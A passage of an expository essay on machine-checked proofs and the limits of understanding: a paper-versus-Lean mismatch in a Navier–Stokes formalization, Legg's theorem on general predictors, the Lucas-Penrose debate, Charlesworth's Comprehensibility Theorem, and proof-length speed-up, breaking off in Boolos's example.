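The main example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the paper. The Lean version often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions (how fast they change) than the corresponding results in the paper. Suppose a lemma in the paper covers all functions whose slope stays below 10, but its Lean version covers only those whose slope stays below 1. If the rest of the Lean proof uses only functions of the second kind, the final theorem is still proved. But the paper relies on the lemma for steeper functions, and the computer has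 not checked those cases.

Hansen's team also asked OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra about Lemma 8.6, and it agreed with them. Its agreement adds little, since AI models are far from perfect at judging whether a formal statement matches its source. The comparison between the lemma and the code is much better evidence, because other people can repeat it.

Hansen doesn't think the problem is fatal. He believes the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

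That reply is compatible with everything Hansen's team found. OpenAI had described its code as a formalization of the results in the paper, which could mean just the final theorems. But if the code and the paper contain different proofs, Lean has checked only the one in the code, and people are trying to learn from the one in the paper. The paper's proof would then be no better verified than that of any long manuscript that referees haven't finished checking.

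### A missing explanation and a mismatched one

In both cases the evidence for the theorem comes from the Lean code and depends on what the formal statement means. Alpöge aimed to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis that was in Mathlib before he had a proof, so he could not have adjusted it to suit his argument. For Navier–Stokes, somebody outside OpenAI had to compare the company's formal statements with the Clay Institute's alternatives (C) and (D). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement of such a comparison by 20 September, twelve days after the release. The Riemann proof had undergone most of its checks, including a check of its formal statement, within two days.

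Anyone who opened Alpöge's files could see that they contained no explanation. Readers of the Navier–Stokes paper had an explanation and good reason to think that a computer had checked it. A specialist who couldn't make Lemma 8.6 work would naturally have assumed that the mistake was her own and kept looking for it.

The Navier–Stokes paper may still be the more useful of the two for learning. It sets out an argument in sentences, and even a flawed argument can contain a useful idea, as Kempe's did. Alpöge's release contained a few paragraphs and 17 million lines of code, and almost everything people now understand about the proof comes from explanations others have produced since. But those explanations could have the same defect as OpenAI's paper. Although the kernel has checked the code, no one has checked that a 1,155-page account written largely by AI describes it accurately.

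People who formalize a large theorem often begin with a blueprint, which helps keep the proof and its explanation together. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a blueprint as a map of every formalized statement and how those statements depend on one another. Volunteers then prove the statements one at a time, so the explanation exists before the code does.

For proofs that already exist, authors can list the differences between the text and the formal version. OpenAI has done this for at least one of its later manuscripts. The paper's theorem is about two-dimensional shapes built from triangles, and according to the notes that come with the Lean code, the formal version leaves out the requirement of two dimensions. *On the number of elite primes* gives a more detailed list, which covers the assumptions its Lean code doesn't prove, the remarks and numerical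 data the code leaves out, and the lemma the code proves differently from the text. The list shows a reader which parts of the paper the computer has checked, so she knows what she still has to check herself.

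## Why powerful predictors resist mathematical analysis

The machine-written proofs of 2026 are hard to read, but some true statements have no proof to read. Legg showed in 2006 that any formal system mathematicians use will lack proofs of some true statements about programs that can learn every pattern up to some level of complexity. Such programs exist, but beyond a certain level nobody can prove in that system that any particular program is one of them.

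Solomonoff induction can be written in one line and learns any computable pattern. Its main defect is that no computer can run it. Shane Legg asked whether a program that does run could be almost as general and almost as simple. He concluded that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist".

### Learning to predict a sequence

A predictor, in Legg's sense, is a program that reads a finite string of zeros and ones and outputs a guess at the next bit. It must give an answer for every string. It learns to predict an infinite sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ if all its guesses are right from some point on. If $p(x_1 \ldots x_n)$ is the guess of predictor $p$ after $n$ bits, this means that there is a number $m$ such that

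$$p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n) = x_{n+1} \quad \text{for every } n \ge m$$

This standard is generous. The predictor has unlimited time and memory, it may make a million mistakes before it stops making them, and nobody needs to know when it has stopped.

By this standard, very simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a sequence might record a million coin tosses as zeros and ones, then continue with zeros forever. The shortest program for this sequence almost certainly has about a million bits, because it has to contain the tosses. But a predictor that always guesses 0 learns the sequence, because it is right about every digit after the tosses. A slightly longer predictor that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same million tosses forever. These examples raise the possibility that some short predictor could learn every sequence.

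### A sequence on which a predictor always fails

No predictor learns every computable sequence. Anyone who has the predictor's code can generate a sequence on which it fails:

1. Run the predictor on the empty string and write down the opposite of its guess.
2. Run it on the string so far and add the opposite of its new guess.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

If the predictor always guesses 0, the sequence is all 1s. The table shows the first eight bits for this predictor and two others.

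| Predictor | Its guesses | Its opposite sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Guesses 0, then always repeats the last bit | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| Guesses 0 twice, then always repeats the last bit but one | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 |

A person would spot these patterns almost at once, yet each predictor gets every bit of its opposite sequence wrong. A programmer could make the first predictor switch to 1 after a few mistakes. It would then learn 1111…, but it would have a new opposite sequence.

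The argument is older than Legg's paper. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought an inductive method should be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

Predicting with probabilities does not help. The opposite sequence then always continues with the bit that the predictor gave the lower probability, so the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability much above one half and does no better than random guessing.

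### General predictors must be long

Legg added a bound on the complexity of the opposite sequence. A program can generate this sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its predictions. If the predictor's complexity is $K(p)$ and the extra instructions take $c$ bits, the opposite sequence's complexity is at most $K(p)+c$. The instructions are the same for every predictor, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence.

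Let us say that a predictor has power $n$ if it learns every sequence with a complexity of $n$ or less. It does not learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above $n$. Therefore

$$n < K(\text{opposite sequence}) \le K(p) + c, \quad\text{and so}\quad K(p) > n - c$$

If $c$ is 100 bits, for example, a predictor with power 10,000 must have a complexity of more than 9,900.

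A predictor of roughly this size does exist. It relies mainly on $h$, the number of programs of $n$ bits or fewer that write an infinite sequence. The predictor runs all the programs side by side until $h$ of them have written one bit more than it has seen so far. It then finds one whose output matches what it has seen, and guesses that program's next bit.

Early guesses can be wrong, because a program that will stop after 500 bits looks just like one that will never stop. After enough bits, only the $h$ endless programs are still writing, and those that differ from the sequence being predicted have been ruled out, so every later guess is right.

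There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of $n$ bits or fewer, so $h$ fits into $n+1$ bits, plus a little extra to mark where the number ends. The rest of the predictor has a fixed length. The simplest predictor with power $n$ therefore has a complexity close to $n$.

No program can calculate $h$ for every $n$. If such a program existed, a programmer could replace the long number $h$ in the predictor with that program and $n$. For large $n$, the predictor would then be much shorter than the theorem allows.

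Even a single sequence can require a long predictor. For any $n$, Legg constructs one that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn. At each step, he finds the short predictor with the fewest mistakes so far and makes the next bit the opposite of its guess. Suppose there are only two predictors, one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1, and ties go to the first. The sequence is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and each predictor is wrong half the time. In general, no short predictor can stop making mistakes, because it would eventually have the best record and the next bit would then be the opposite of its guess.

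### Where proofs run out

The incompleteness theorem in Legg's paper is about statements of the form "predictor $p$ has power $n$". Let F be any consistent formal system that can express them. He proves that there is a number $m$ such that, for every $n$ above $m$, F cannot prove any true statement of this form. The proof uses a search program:

1. Go through all the proofs in F, one after another.
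2. Stop at the first one that concludes that some predictor has power $n$.
3. Print that predictor.

The search program is short. It contains the rules of F, some code for listing proofs, and the number $n$, which takes a little more than $\log_2 n$ bits to write. If the rules and the code take 1,000 bits and $n$ is 10,000, the program has about 1,020 bits. Any predictor it printed would have a complexity of at most about 1,020, because a program of that length would produce it. But a predictor with power 10,000 must have a complexity of nearly 10,000. So the search never ends, and F contains no proof of the kind the program searches for.

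We assumed that F is consistent. If F also includes ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove a false statement of this form, so the search cannot stop at a weak predictor. If F did prove such a statement, it could also prove that the predictor is too short to have power $n$, and would contradict itself.

According to Legg, $m$ would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, though he does not show the calculation. Mathematicians could get past the limit by adding "this predictor has power 10,000" to F as an axiom. But the axiom would have to contain nearly 10,000 bits of information, and they could not prove it from F.

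He argued that the same limits apply to agents, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. Very powerful agents must be complex, and mathematicians cannot discover them by proof. He expected researchers would eventually have to develop very general prediction programs mainly by experiment.

### Why Solomonoff induction is different

Legg's theorem does not apply to Solomonoff induction, because computing the sequence that contradicts a predictor's every prediction requires running the predictor. No program can run Solomonoff induction, so the sequence that contradicts it is not computable, and Solomonoff induction is only guaranteed to learn computable sequences.

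Its main guarantees are also easy to prove. Sterkenburg gives a short argument that covers any method that takes a weighted average of a pool of predictors. Let $\mu_i(x)$ be the probability that predictor $i$ gives to the string $x$, and let $w_i$ be that predictor's starting weight. The average gives $x$ the probability $\xi(x)$, which is a sum that includes $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$. Therefore

$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x), \quad\text{and so}\quad -\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

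A standard penalty for a prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened. A probability of one half gets a penalty of 1 bit, and a quarter gets 2 bits. If a predictor has a weight of 1/1,024 in a weighted average of predictors, the average's total penalty can exceed that predictor's by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, compare averaging over hypotheses with always following the single most probable one. If the true source of the data has a weight of $2^{-100}$, averaging has an expected total error of at most about 69, measured by the distance between predicted and true probabilities. Their bound for the second method is more than $10^{31}$. The second method often does much better than its bound, but not always. So mathematicians know a good deal about ideal methods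 that no computer could run.

A computer can approximate Solomonoff's simple theory, and its predictions eventually settle down, but nobody can tell when they are close to their final values. The computer runs more programs for longer and adds the weights of those whose output fits the data, so its estimates of Solomonoff's sums never fall. But a prediction is one sum divided by another, so it can rise or fall. If the sums are 0.3 and 0.5 after a day, the predicted probability is 60%. If they are 0.3 and 0.6 after a week, it falls to 50%, and if they are 0.42 and 0.7 after a month, it is back at 60%.

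Anyone who wants a prediction therefore has to stop the calculation early. As Sterkenburg points out, if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable method, which cannot be universal because, as with any other computable predictor, some computable sequence always does the opposite of what it predicts. If no program could make that decision, the method still cannot be computed.

### The sequences that cause the trouble

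A predictor with power $n$ has to learn every sequence up to complexity $n$, including some that would take an unimaginably long time to write. Legg shows that these slow sequences are the entire source of the difficulty. He describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, finishes writing the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. It works for such sequences however complex they are. After seeing $n$ bits, it does the following:

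1. Run every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps.
2. Keep the programs whose output matches the $n$ bits so far and continues for at least one more.
3. Put these programs in a fixed order and guess the next bit of the first one.

A program that writes the sequence fast enough appears somewhere in this order. Any earlier program that writes the same sequence is harmless to follow. Every other earlier program eventually writes a wrong bit or stops writing, and drops out.

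The limit of $2^n$ steps does not exclude any sequence that anyone could observe for long, because it allows about $10^{90}$ steps for the 300th bit, far more than any computer could carry out. The proof also works with limits that grow even faster, such as $2^{2^n}$.

There is an elegant, computable theory of prediction for every sequence that a real computer could keep producing. The predictor is short, and the proof that it works is easy to follow. It would be useless in practice, because it takes longer to run than the sequences take to generate, and nobody knows how many mistakes it will make before it starts predicting correctly.

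Legg thought that restricting the sequences in this way made the problem trivial. He suggested also limiting the predictor's resources and asking how quickly it learns. But when both the sequences and the predictor are limited, the sequence that does the opposite of each guess becomes a problem again. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so if a predictor needs a second for each guess, a computer can generate a sequence that defeats it at almost the same speed.

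A card player with an exact copy of her opponent's prediction program could always do the opposite of what it predicts. Outside such contests, there is little reason to expect data to depend on how one particular predictor works.

### Whether a short learning rule escapes

The code that trains a neural network is usually far shorter than the trained network, which may contain billions of numbers. A short learning rule with enough data might therefore seem able to avoid Legg's theorem, since most of the complexity would come from the data.

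But in Legg's definition, the predictor already receives all the data so far. The predictor is the learning rule itself, so what it learns from the sequence doesn't add to its complexity. A rule of 100,000 bits still has an opposite sequence about as simple as itself, and it never learns to predict that sequence, no matter how much of the sequence it sees. Legg concludes that predicting the hardest sequences takes special information that nobody can get by observing them.

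A short rule can predict sequences that are not extremely slow to generate. The predictor with the $2^n$ limit always has the same short code, but after $n$ bits it may be relying on an $n$-bit program that it found by searching, so in this case the complexity comes from the data.

A network already trained on other data counts as a long predictor. The theorem limits its power to roughly its length, so greater length can be an advantage.

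The theorem sets a minimum length for predictors with power $n$. It does not establish that AI systems must become harder to interpret as they get better, though people have cited it as evidence of this. A system can be very useful without having power $n$ for any large $n$, and length is a poor measure of how hard a program is to understand.

For $n = 10{,}000$, the predictor with the number $h$ consists of a procedure that can be described in one paragraph and a number of up to about 3,000 digits. A reader can understand exactly how it works and prove that it has power 10,000 if $h$ is correct, but she cannot prove that $h$ is correct. A trained network of the same length might be far harder to understand, because it may not follow such a simple procedure, but Kolmogorov complexity does not distinguish between the two.

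### What mathematicians can still prove

The incompleteness theorem rules out only proofs that a particular predictor has power $n$ for some large $n$. Mathematicians can prove useful things about a predictor without settling its power. For example, the weighted average of a thousand computable predictors is computable. If they all start with equal weights, the average's total penalty is never more than $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, above that of the best one. This bound holds for every sequence, however complex the predictors are, and nobody has to know in advance which one is best.

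Legg and colleagues mention prediction with expert advice, a field with similar guarantees that hold no matter where the data come from. These guarantees are only relative to a pool of predictors, all of which may be bad, but they are theorems about programs that can run.

Sterkenburg argues that researchers should study the biases and limits of particular learning methods rather than aim at a universal one. Every learning method that can run has an inductive bias, meaning that it suits some kinds of data and not others. He doubts that Solomonoff induction offers much guidance. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it under some choice of universal machine and time limit, so calling a predictor an approximation explains very little.

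Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who chose the numbers inside neural networks at random and looked at which functions the networks computed. Simple functions, as measured by a method taken from file compression, came up far more often than complex ones. If real-world data are simple in the same way, this could help explain why trained networks do well on new examples. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but rejects the idea that networks are approaching a single universal standard of simplicity. He thinks the study identifies one particular bias, and that researchers still have to find out which data it suits.

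Mingard's team relied on sampling networks, much as Legg expected researchers would. Legg's theorem did not make this necessary, because the team was not trying to prove that any network learns every sequence up to some complexity.

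## Whether a mind can understand itself or its equal

Legg's theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors. Philosophers and logicians have also studied what a mind can prove about itself or about an equally capable mind. The debate began with the argument that people can outdo any machine because they can see the truth of a statement that the machine cannot prove.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

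The philosopher John Lucas gave this argument in a talk in 1959 and published it in 1961. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived it in 1989. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose my mind is a machine. Then some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that I can prove.
2. F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence G that F cannot prove.
4. I can follow Gödel's reasoning, so I can see that G is true.
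5. I can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step.

Lucas concluded that "we can never, not even in principle, have a mechanical model of the mind".

The trouble is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including G, and G would then be false. F can itself prove "if F is consistent, then G", so a person has an advantage over the machine only if she also knows that F is consistent.

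It can be very hard to find out whether a formal system is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, adds the Riemann hypothesis to ordinary arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis were false, some number would violate Robin's inequality, and arithmetic could prove this by calculation, so the new system would contradict itself. The system is therefore consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. A proof by Alpöge and Claude has since settled this case, but Lucas's argument requires that people can settle every such case. No machine can do that, so anyone who assumes that people can has already assumed that they are not machines.

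Lucas replied that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, and must assume it to think at all. Even if he is right, "I am consistent" is a different claim from "F is consistent". Chalmers (1995) explains in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that if we know that we are sound, meaning that we prove only truths, and that F captures our reasoning, then we know that F is sound. A defender of AI can accept that we are sound and still deny that we could know F captures our reasoning.

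Lucas later described his argument as a recipe for refuting any particular machine proposed as a model of the mind (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*). To use the recipe, one must still know that the machine is consistent. According to *Will AI Succeed?*, no argument that minds do something uncomputable has won general acceptance, whereas everyone accepts the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable.

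### Benacerraf's reply

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf tried to rescue whatever was valid in Lucas's argument. He first considered Lucas's imagined contest, in which a mechanist keeps proposing machines and Lucas finds the flaw in each. Benacerraf pointed out that the mechanist is only human and may be able to design only fairly simple machines. Lucas could defeat all of those without defeating every possible machine. Lucas also needs to see each machine's program, because he can't construct its Gödel sentence from its output alone.

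Benacerraf then rebuilt the argument carefully and found that it refutes a combination of three claims about a machine W:

- I can prove that W's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that W proves only things that follow from what I can prove.
- W can prove everything that follows from what I can prove.

Suppose all of these claims are true. Everything I can prove is true, so its consequences are consistent. By the second claim, I can then prove that W is consistent, and by the third, W can prove it too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that contains basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so W must be inconsistent. That is impossible if everything W proves is true.

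Lucas wanted to reject the claim that W can prove everything I can, but we could also keep it and reject one of the others. Perhaps I am a machine with a program so complicated that I can't find out what it is. Benacerraf concluded that if he was a Turing machine, his own nature prevented him from obeying Socrates' command to "know thyself".

The result also applies to a mind's equal. Suppose someone gives me a readable copy of my own program without telling me whose it is. Benacerraf's argument shows that I can't prove both that it contains basic arithmetic and that it proves only what I could. Psychologists don't usually try to prove that their patients are consistent, so one listener's conclusion that psychology as we know it must be impossible seems much too strong. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, points out that I might still have very good inductive evidence that I am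 a particular machine. If the machine's program had correctly predicted my answers to ten thousand mathematical questions, I would have good reason to believe it was mine, even without a proof.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel was more careful than Lucas. In a lecture in 1951, he argued that at least one of the following is true:

- The human mind, even in pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine.
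- Some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof the human mind could conceive would settle them.

Suppose the human mind proves exactly the same statements as some machine, and that all these statements are true. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement that the machine cannot prove. The machine can't prove the statement's negation either, because the negation is false. Since the mind can prove no more than the machine, no human could ever prove or disprove the statement.

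Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he knew that he had not proved either belief. Koellner shows that Gödel also saw that the mind might be equivalent to a machine that cannot fully understand its own functioning.

The "mind" here is an idealized one that makes no mistakes and knows every logical truth, including some with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner accepts this idealization only for the sake of argument, to concede as much as possible to opponents of mechanism. Under similar assumptions, the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out what an idealized mind could know about itself.

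| Claim | Compatible with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| The mind is equivalent to some machine | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that it is equivalent to some machine | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows it is equivalent to | No (Reinhardt) |

A person can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Similarly, a mind could know that it is a machine without knowing which machine it is. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose confused these two kinds of knowledge. The incompatibility in the last row is a theorem, but it doesn't show that the mind is not a machine.

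Even that incompatibility depends on the assumption that the mind knows that whatever it knows is true. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) drops this assumption and constructs a machine that knows its own program. An ordinary person might be willing to give up the assumption in return for that knowledge, since she already has reason to doubt some of what she thinks she has proved.

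The claim that some problems are absolutely unsolvable is about what people can prove. It differs from cognitive closure, the idea that human minds lack the concepts needed to understand some truths.

### Penrose's second argument and the liar paradox

In 1994 Penrose published a new argument meant to avoid the objection that people may not know which machine they are. It runs roughly as follows. Suppose I am F. I am sound, so F is sound, and so is the larger system F′, which adds the statement "I am F" to what F can prove. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ should be able to prove everything I can work out by supposing I am F, and it can't prove its own Gödel sentence. So I am not F, whatever F is.

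This argument applies the words "true" and "provable" to statements that involve truth and provability. Doing so can lead to contradictions, as with the sentence "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Shapiro argues in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if he places no restrictions on these words. The usual restrictions either break the argument or make it depend on further assumptions. Koellner (2018) agrees in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that the argument needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to themselves. Stern proves in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. He finds a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but considers the resulting argument implausible.

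Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a similar criticism of the whole approach in 1998. They objected that people can be inconsistent, and that "the method mathematicians use to correctly decide problems" has no exact meaning. Anyone who treats it as a definite object can end up in the same kind of paradox as the liar. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses their criticism and gives an example:

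> No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true.

Suppose the sentence is false. Then some human can correctly prove that it is true, so it is true. It therefore can't be false. But this reasoning looks like a human's correct proof that the sentence is true, which would make it false.

Benacerraf had found the same problem in his own work. In an appendix, he derived a contradiction from little more than the principle that whatever he can prove is true. He had used this principle throughout his reconstruction of Lucas's argument, so he admitted that the contradiction cast serious doubt even on his modest conclusion. He hoped someone could repair the principle without losing the result.

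### A game about programs that stop

The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth wanted a theorem about understanding software that would avoid these problems. He published the Comprehensibility Theorem in 2006 and explained it at length in 2014. He introduces it with a game called CHESS, short for "CHEcking the Stopping of Software".

Two players receive the text of a program that takes no input. Each tries to decide whether the program would ever halt if it had unlimited time and memory, and may answer "halts" or "does not halt", or give no answer. A player wins if her answer is right and her opponent's is wrong. She can also win by proving that her answer is right and that her opponent will not give the right answer, which is useful against an opponent who never replies.

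The game covers much of mathematics. A program could go through every possible map and halt if it found one that needs more than four colours. The four-colour theorem is equivalent to the claim that this program never halts. Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to a similar claim about a program of fewer than two dozen lines.

Suppose one player is a program, S. A programmer who has its code can write a program S′ that runs S on the question of whether S′ halts, then halts if S outputs "no" and loops forever if S outputs "yes".

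| S's answer about S′ | What S′ does |
|---|---|
| "Halts" | Runs forever |
| "Does not halt" | Halts |
| No answer | Runs forever, waiting for one |

S therefore never gives the right answer about S′. This is the construction from the halting problem, but Charlesworth doesn't assume that S is always right, and S could be wrong about every program.

A human player who knows enough about S can win the round about S′. If she knows that S gives a particular wrong answer, she can give the opposite one. If she knows that S gives no wrong answer, she can infer that it gives no answer, because either answer would be wrong. She can therefore prove that S′ runs forever.

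This is not yet a rigorous proof, because it relies on undefined ideas such as "human" and "correct proof". LaForte, Hayes and Ford could raise the same objection to it as to Lucas's argument. Charlesworth solves this by defining everything mathematically and making the players write their proofs in a fixed formal system.

### The Comprehensibility Theorem

In Charlesworth's summary of the theorem, if an agent A can correctly deduce correctness-related properties of software S, then A can correctly deduce that S lacks A's capability for solving halting problems. The theorem depends on how these terms are defined.

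An agent is any function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The inputs encode questions, and the outputs encode answers, sometimes with attempted proofs. The function may have no output for some questions, and it need not be computable. It could represent a robot, a person, or a team of people with a supercomputer.

The software S is a Turing machine. Whenever it responds to a question about whether a program halts, it must give one of the two possible answers, right or wrong.

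All proofs take place in a formal system F, which must be "adequate". An adequate system contains the standard axioms of arithmetic and proves no false statement of arithmetic. It also contains an infinite list of true axioms about software S and the program S′ that does the opposite of S's answers. One of these axioms is that if S is software of the right kind and gives no wrong answer about S′, then S′ does not halt.

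A can "correctly deduce correctness-related properties" of S if it meets four conditions:

1. For every program P, A can prove whether or not S gives a wrong answer about P.
2. For every program P, if F can prove what S answers about P, then A can produce such a proof.
3. A can prove that S is software of the right kind, which always gives one of the two answers if it responds at all.
4. A can combine these results with the extra axioms in up to three simple steps, each of which goes from "if X, then Y" and "X" to "Y".

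A can correctly deduce that S lacks its capability if, for at least one program, A can prove whether the program halts and that S does not give the right answer.

That program is S′. The third condition lets A prove that S is software of the right kind. One of the extra axioms then implies in a single step that S is not right about S′. The first condition lets A also prove whether S gives a wrong answer about S′. If S doesn't, another two steps show that S′ never halts. If S does, the second condition lets A prove which answer S gives, and three steps show that the opposite is true. In every case, A has both of the proofs it needs.

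With the extra axioms, A can make this argument without Charlesworth appealing to what a human reader can see. The axioms also mean that A doesn't have to prove from scratch how S and S′ are related.

### How the theorem allows for mistakes

Lucas had to assume that the mind never contradicts itself, because a single contradiction lets a standard formal system prove any statement. Charlesworth separates the agent from F, the system in which it writes its proofs. He compares F with the rules of ordinary chess, which never allow two pieces on the same square. Players can attempt illegal moves without making the rules defective.

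An agent can therefore be wrong about infinitely many other programs and still satisfy the theorem. It may give opposite answers about two programs that differ only trivially, and it doesn't need to know when its proofs are correct. One bad answer doesn't affect the others, because Charlesworth treats an agent as just a set of answers.

But the agent does have to be right about S. Condition 1 covers every program, and for some software this requires infinitely many correct proofs. Charlesworth replaces the assumption that a mind is right about everything with the much weaker assumption that it is right about one thing. Still, no real person could write infinitely many proofs, so applying the theorem to people requires some idealization.

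### What follows for self-understanding

Suppose S solves every halting problem that A solves. If A could correctly deduce S's correctness-related properties, then by the theorem A could prove that S fails on some program that A gets right. That statement is false, and F does not prove false statements of arithmetic, so A cannot correctly deduce those properties of S. This applies to any software that is at least as good as A at solving halting problems, including A's own program if A has one.

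The limit depends on the agent. If a person working with a computer can solve more halting problems than she can alone, the theorem does not rule out the two together deducing things about her that she could not deduce alone, but they could not deduce such things about the team as a whole.

Charlesworth needs a further premise, which he calls Knuth's Thesis, to extend his argument from software to self-understanding in general. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. Charlesworth turns this into the claim that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it.

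Suppose a person wants to understand herself fully. If no program can accurately simulate her, Knuth's Thesis implies that she can't. If some program can, the Comprehensibility Theorem implies that she can't make the required deductions about it. The conclusion holds whether or not people are machines, the question that divided Lucas and Benacerraf.

Charlesworth takes no position on whether Knuth's Thesis is true. The thesis sets a very high standard for understanding. A doctor may understand why a patient has a fever without having a program that accurately simulates the patient's body. If full understanding requires such a program, people may fully understand very little, and their failure to understand themselves would not be unusual.

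### Whether deducing is understanding

In 2006 Charlesworth used "understand" in his theorem. In 2014 he replaced it with "correctly deduce" for greater clarity, and warned readers to rely on his definitions rather than the ordinary meanings of his terms. The change was wise, because understanding and correct deduction can differ even for very simple programs.

It takes a person only a few seconds to fully understand a program that answers "halts" to every question. But it is wrong about a program P exactly when P never halts, so condition 1 requires A to prove, for every P, whether P halts. No agent can do this with axioms and rules that a computer can apply, because a computer could then solve the halting problem by searching through the proofs. Charlesworth's definition also permits systems with uncomputable sets of axioms, such as all the truths of arithmetic, but no person could use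 one of those. So by this definition, people can't correctly deduce the correctness-related properties of this one-line program.

Correct deduction is not enough for understanding either. Alpöge had a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis before he could explain it. An agent could likewise produce millions of lines of valid proof about a piece of software and still be unable to state the main idea of how the software works or predict what would happen if a programmer changed it.

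Charlesworth acknowledges the worry that his definition might be unrealistically strong, and says that the correctness requirements could be greatly reduced. One way to do this is to require A to know the facts about S only for the single program S′, since the proof uses them only there. The program that always answers "halts" is then no longer a problem, because A can easily prove that it answers "halts" about S′ and that S′ runs forever.

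But reducing the requirements also makes the limit less worrying. An agent facing software as capable as itself could not prove a few facts about how the software responds to one program, written to do the opposite of what the software answers. The theorem does not rule out the agent knowing what every part of the software does, predicting its answers to ordinary questions, and repairing it when it breaks.

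People have cited the Comprehensibility Theorem as evidence that humans could not understand AI software as capable as themselves. It supports this only if "understand" means being able to make Charlesworth's deductions. The original theorem rules out a kind of knowledge that people lack even about some trivial programs. Someone who failed to meet even the reduced requirements could still understand the software in most of the ways that matter to an engineer.

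Charlesworth describes the theorem as limited in scope but hopes it will lead to broader results. He notes that for many years after 1931, most mathematicians probably saw no connection between Gödel's theorem and their own problems, because Gödel's unprovable sentence was about the formal system itself. Logicians later found that the standard axioms of arithmetic or set theory cannot settle some ordinary mathematical questions. A comparable discovery here would be an ordinary question about a piece of software that no agent of equal ability could answer, such as why the software makes a certain kind of mistake.

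## Whether some truths are beyond human understanding

Charlesworth's theorem is about agents facing software as capable as themselves. Other arguments are meant to show that people will never be able to understand some correct results, whatever the subject. The simplest is about the length of proofs.

### Short theorems with long proofs

Let F be a consistent formal system with the usual arithmetic. With Gödel's method of code numbers, F can express a sentence that amounts to this:

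> This sentence has no derivation in F with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols.

If F had a derivation of the sentence with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols, F could also prove by calculation that this derivation exists, and F would be inconsistent. So there is no such derivation, and the sentence is true. F can still prove the sentence by checking that no string of fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols is a derivation of it. But every proof of the sentence in F has at least $10^{100}$ symbols, so nobody could ever write one down.

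Anyone who assumes that F is consistent can still see in a minute why the sentence is true. F cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem, but a stronger system can assume it as an axiom and prove the sentence in about a page. If we replace $10^{100}$ with a much larger number, this short proof hardly changes, while the shortest proof in F becomes as long as we like.

Gödel announced a general result of this kind, now called the speed-up theorem, without proof in 1936. Cavagnetto, in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, credits later proofs to Parikh, Krajíček and Buss. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, Buss (1994) proved a version that compares systems of arithmetic of different orders. First-order arithmetic can make general claims only about numbers. Second-order arithmetic can also make them about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic about sets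 of those sets, and so on. For each order, there is an infinite collection of theorems that the next order up can prove within some fixed number of steps. The lower order can also prove each of them, but no fixed number of steps is enough for them all.

### Boolos's curious inference

A sentence about its own derivations is hardly something people wanted to know. In 1987 the logician George Boolos published a more natural example in a paper called "A Curious Inference". It has five premises:

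- $f(n, 1) = 2$
- $f(1, x+1) = f(1, x) + 2$
- $f(n+1, x+1) = f(n, f(n+1, x))$
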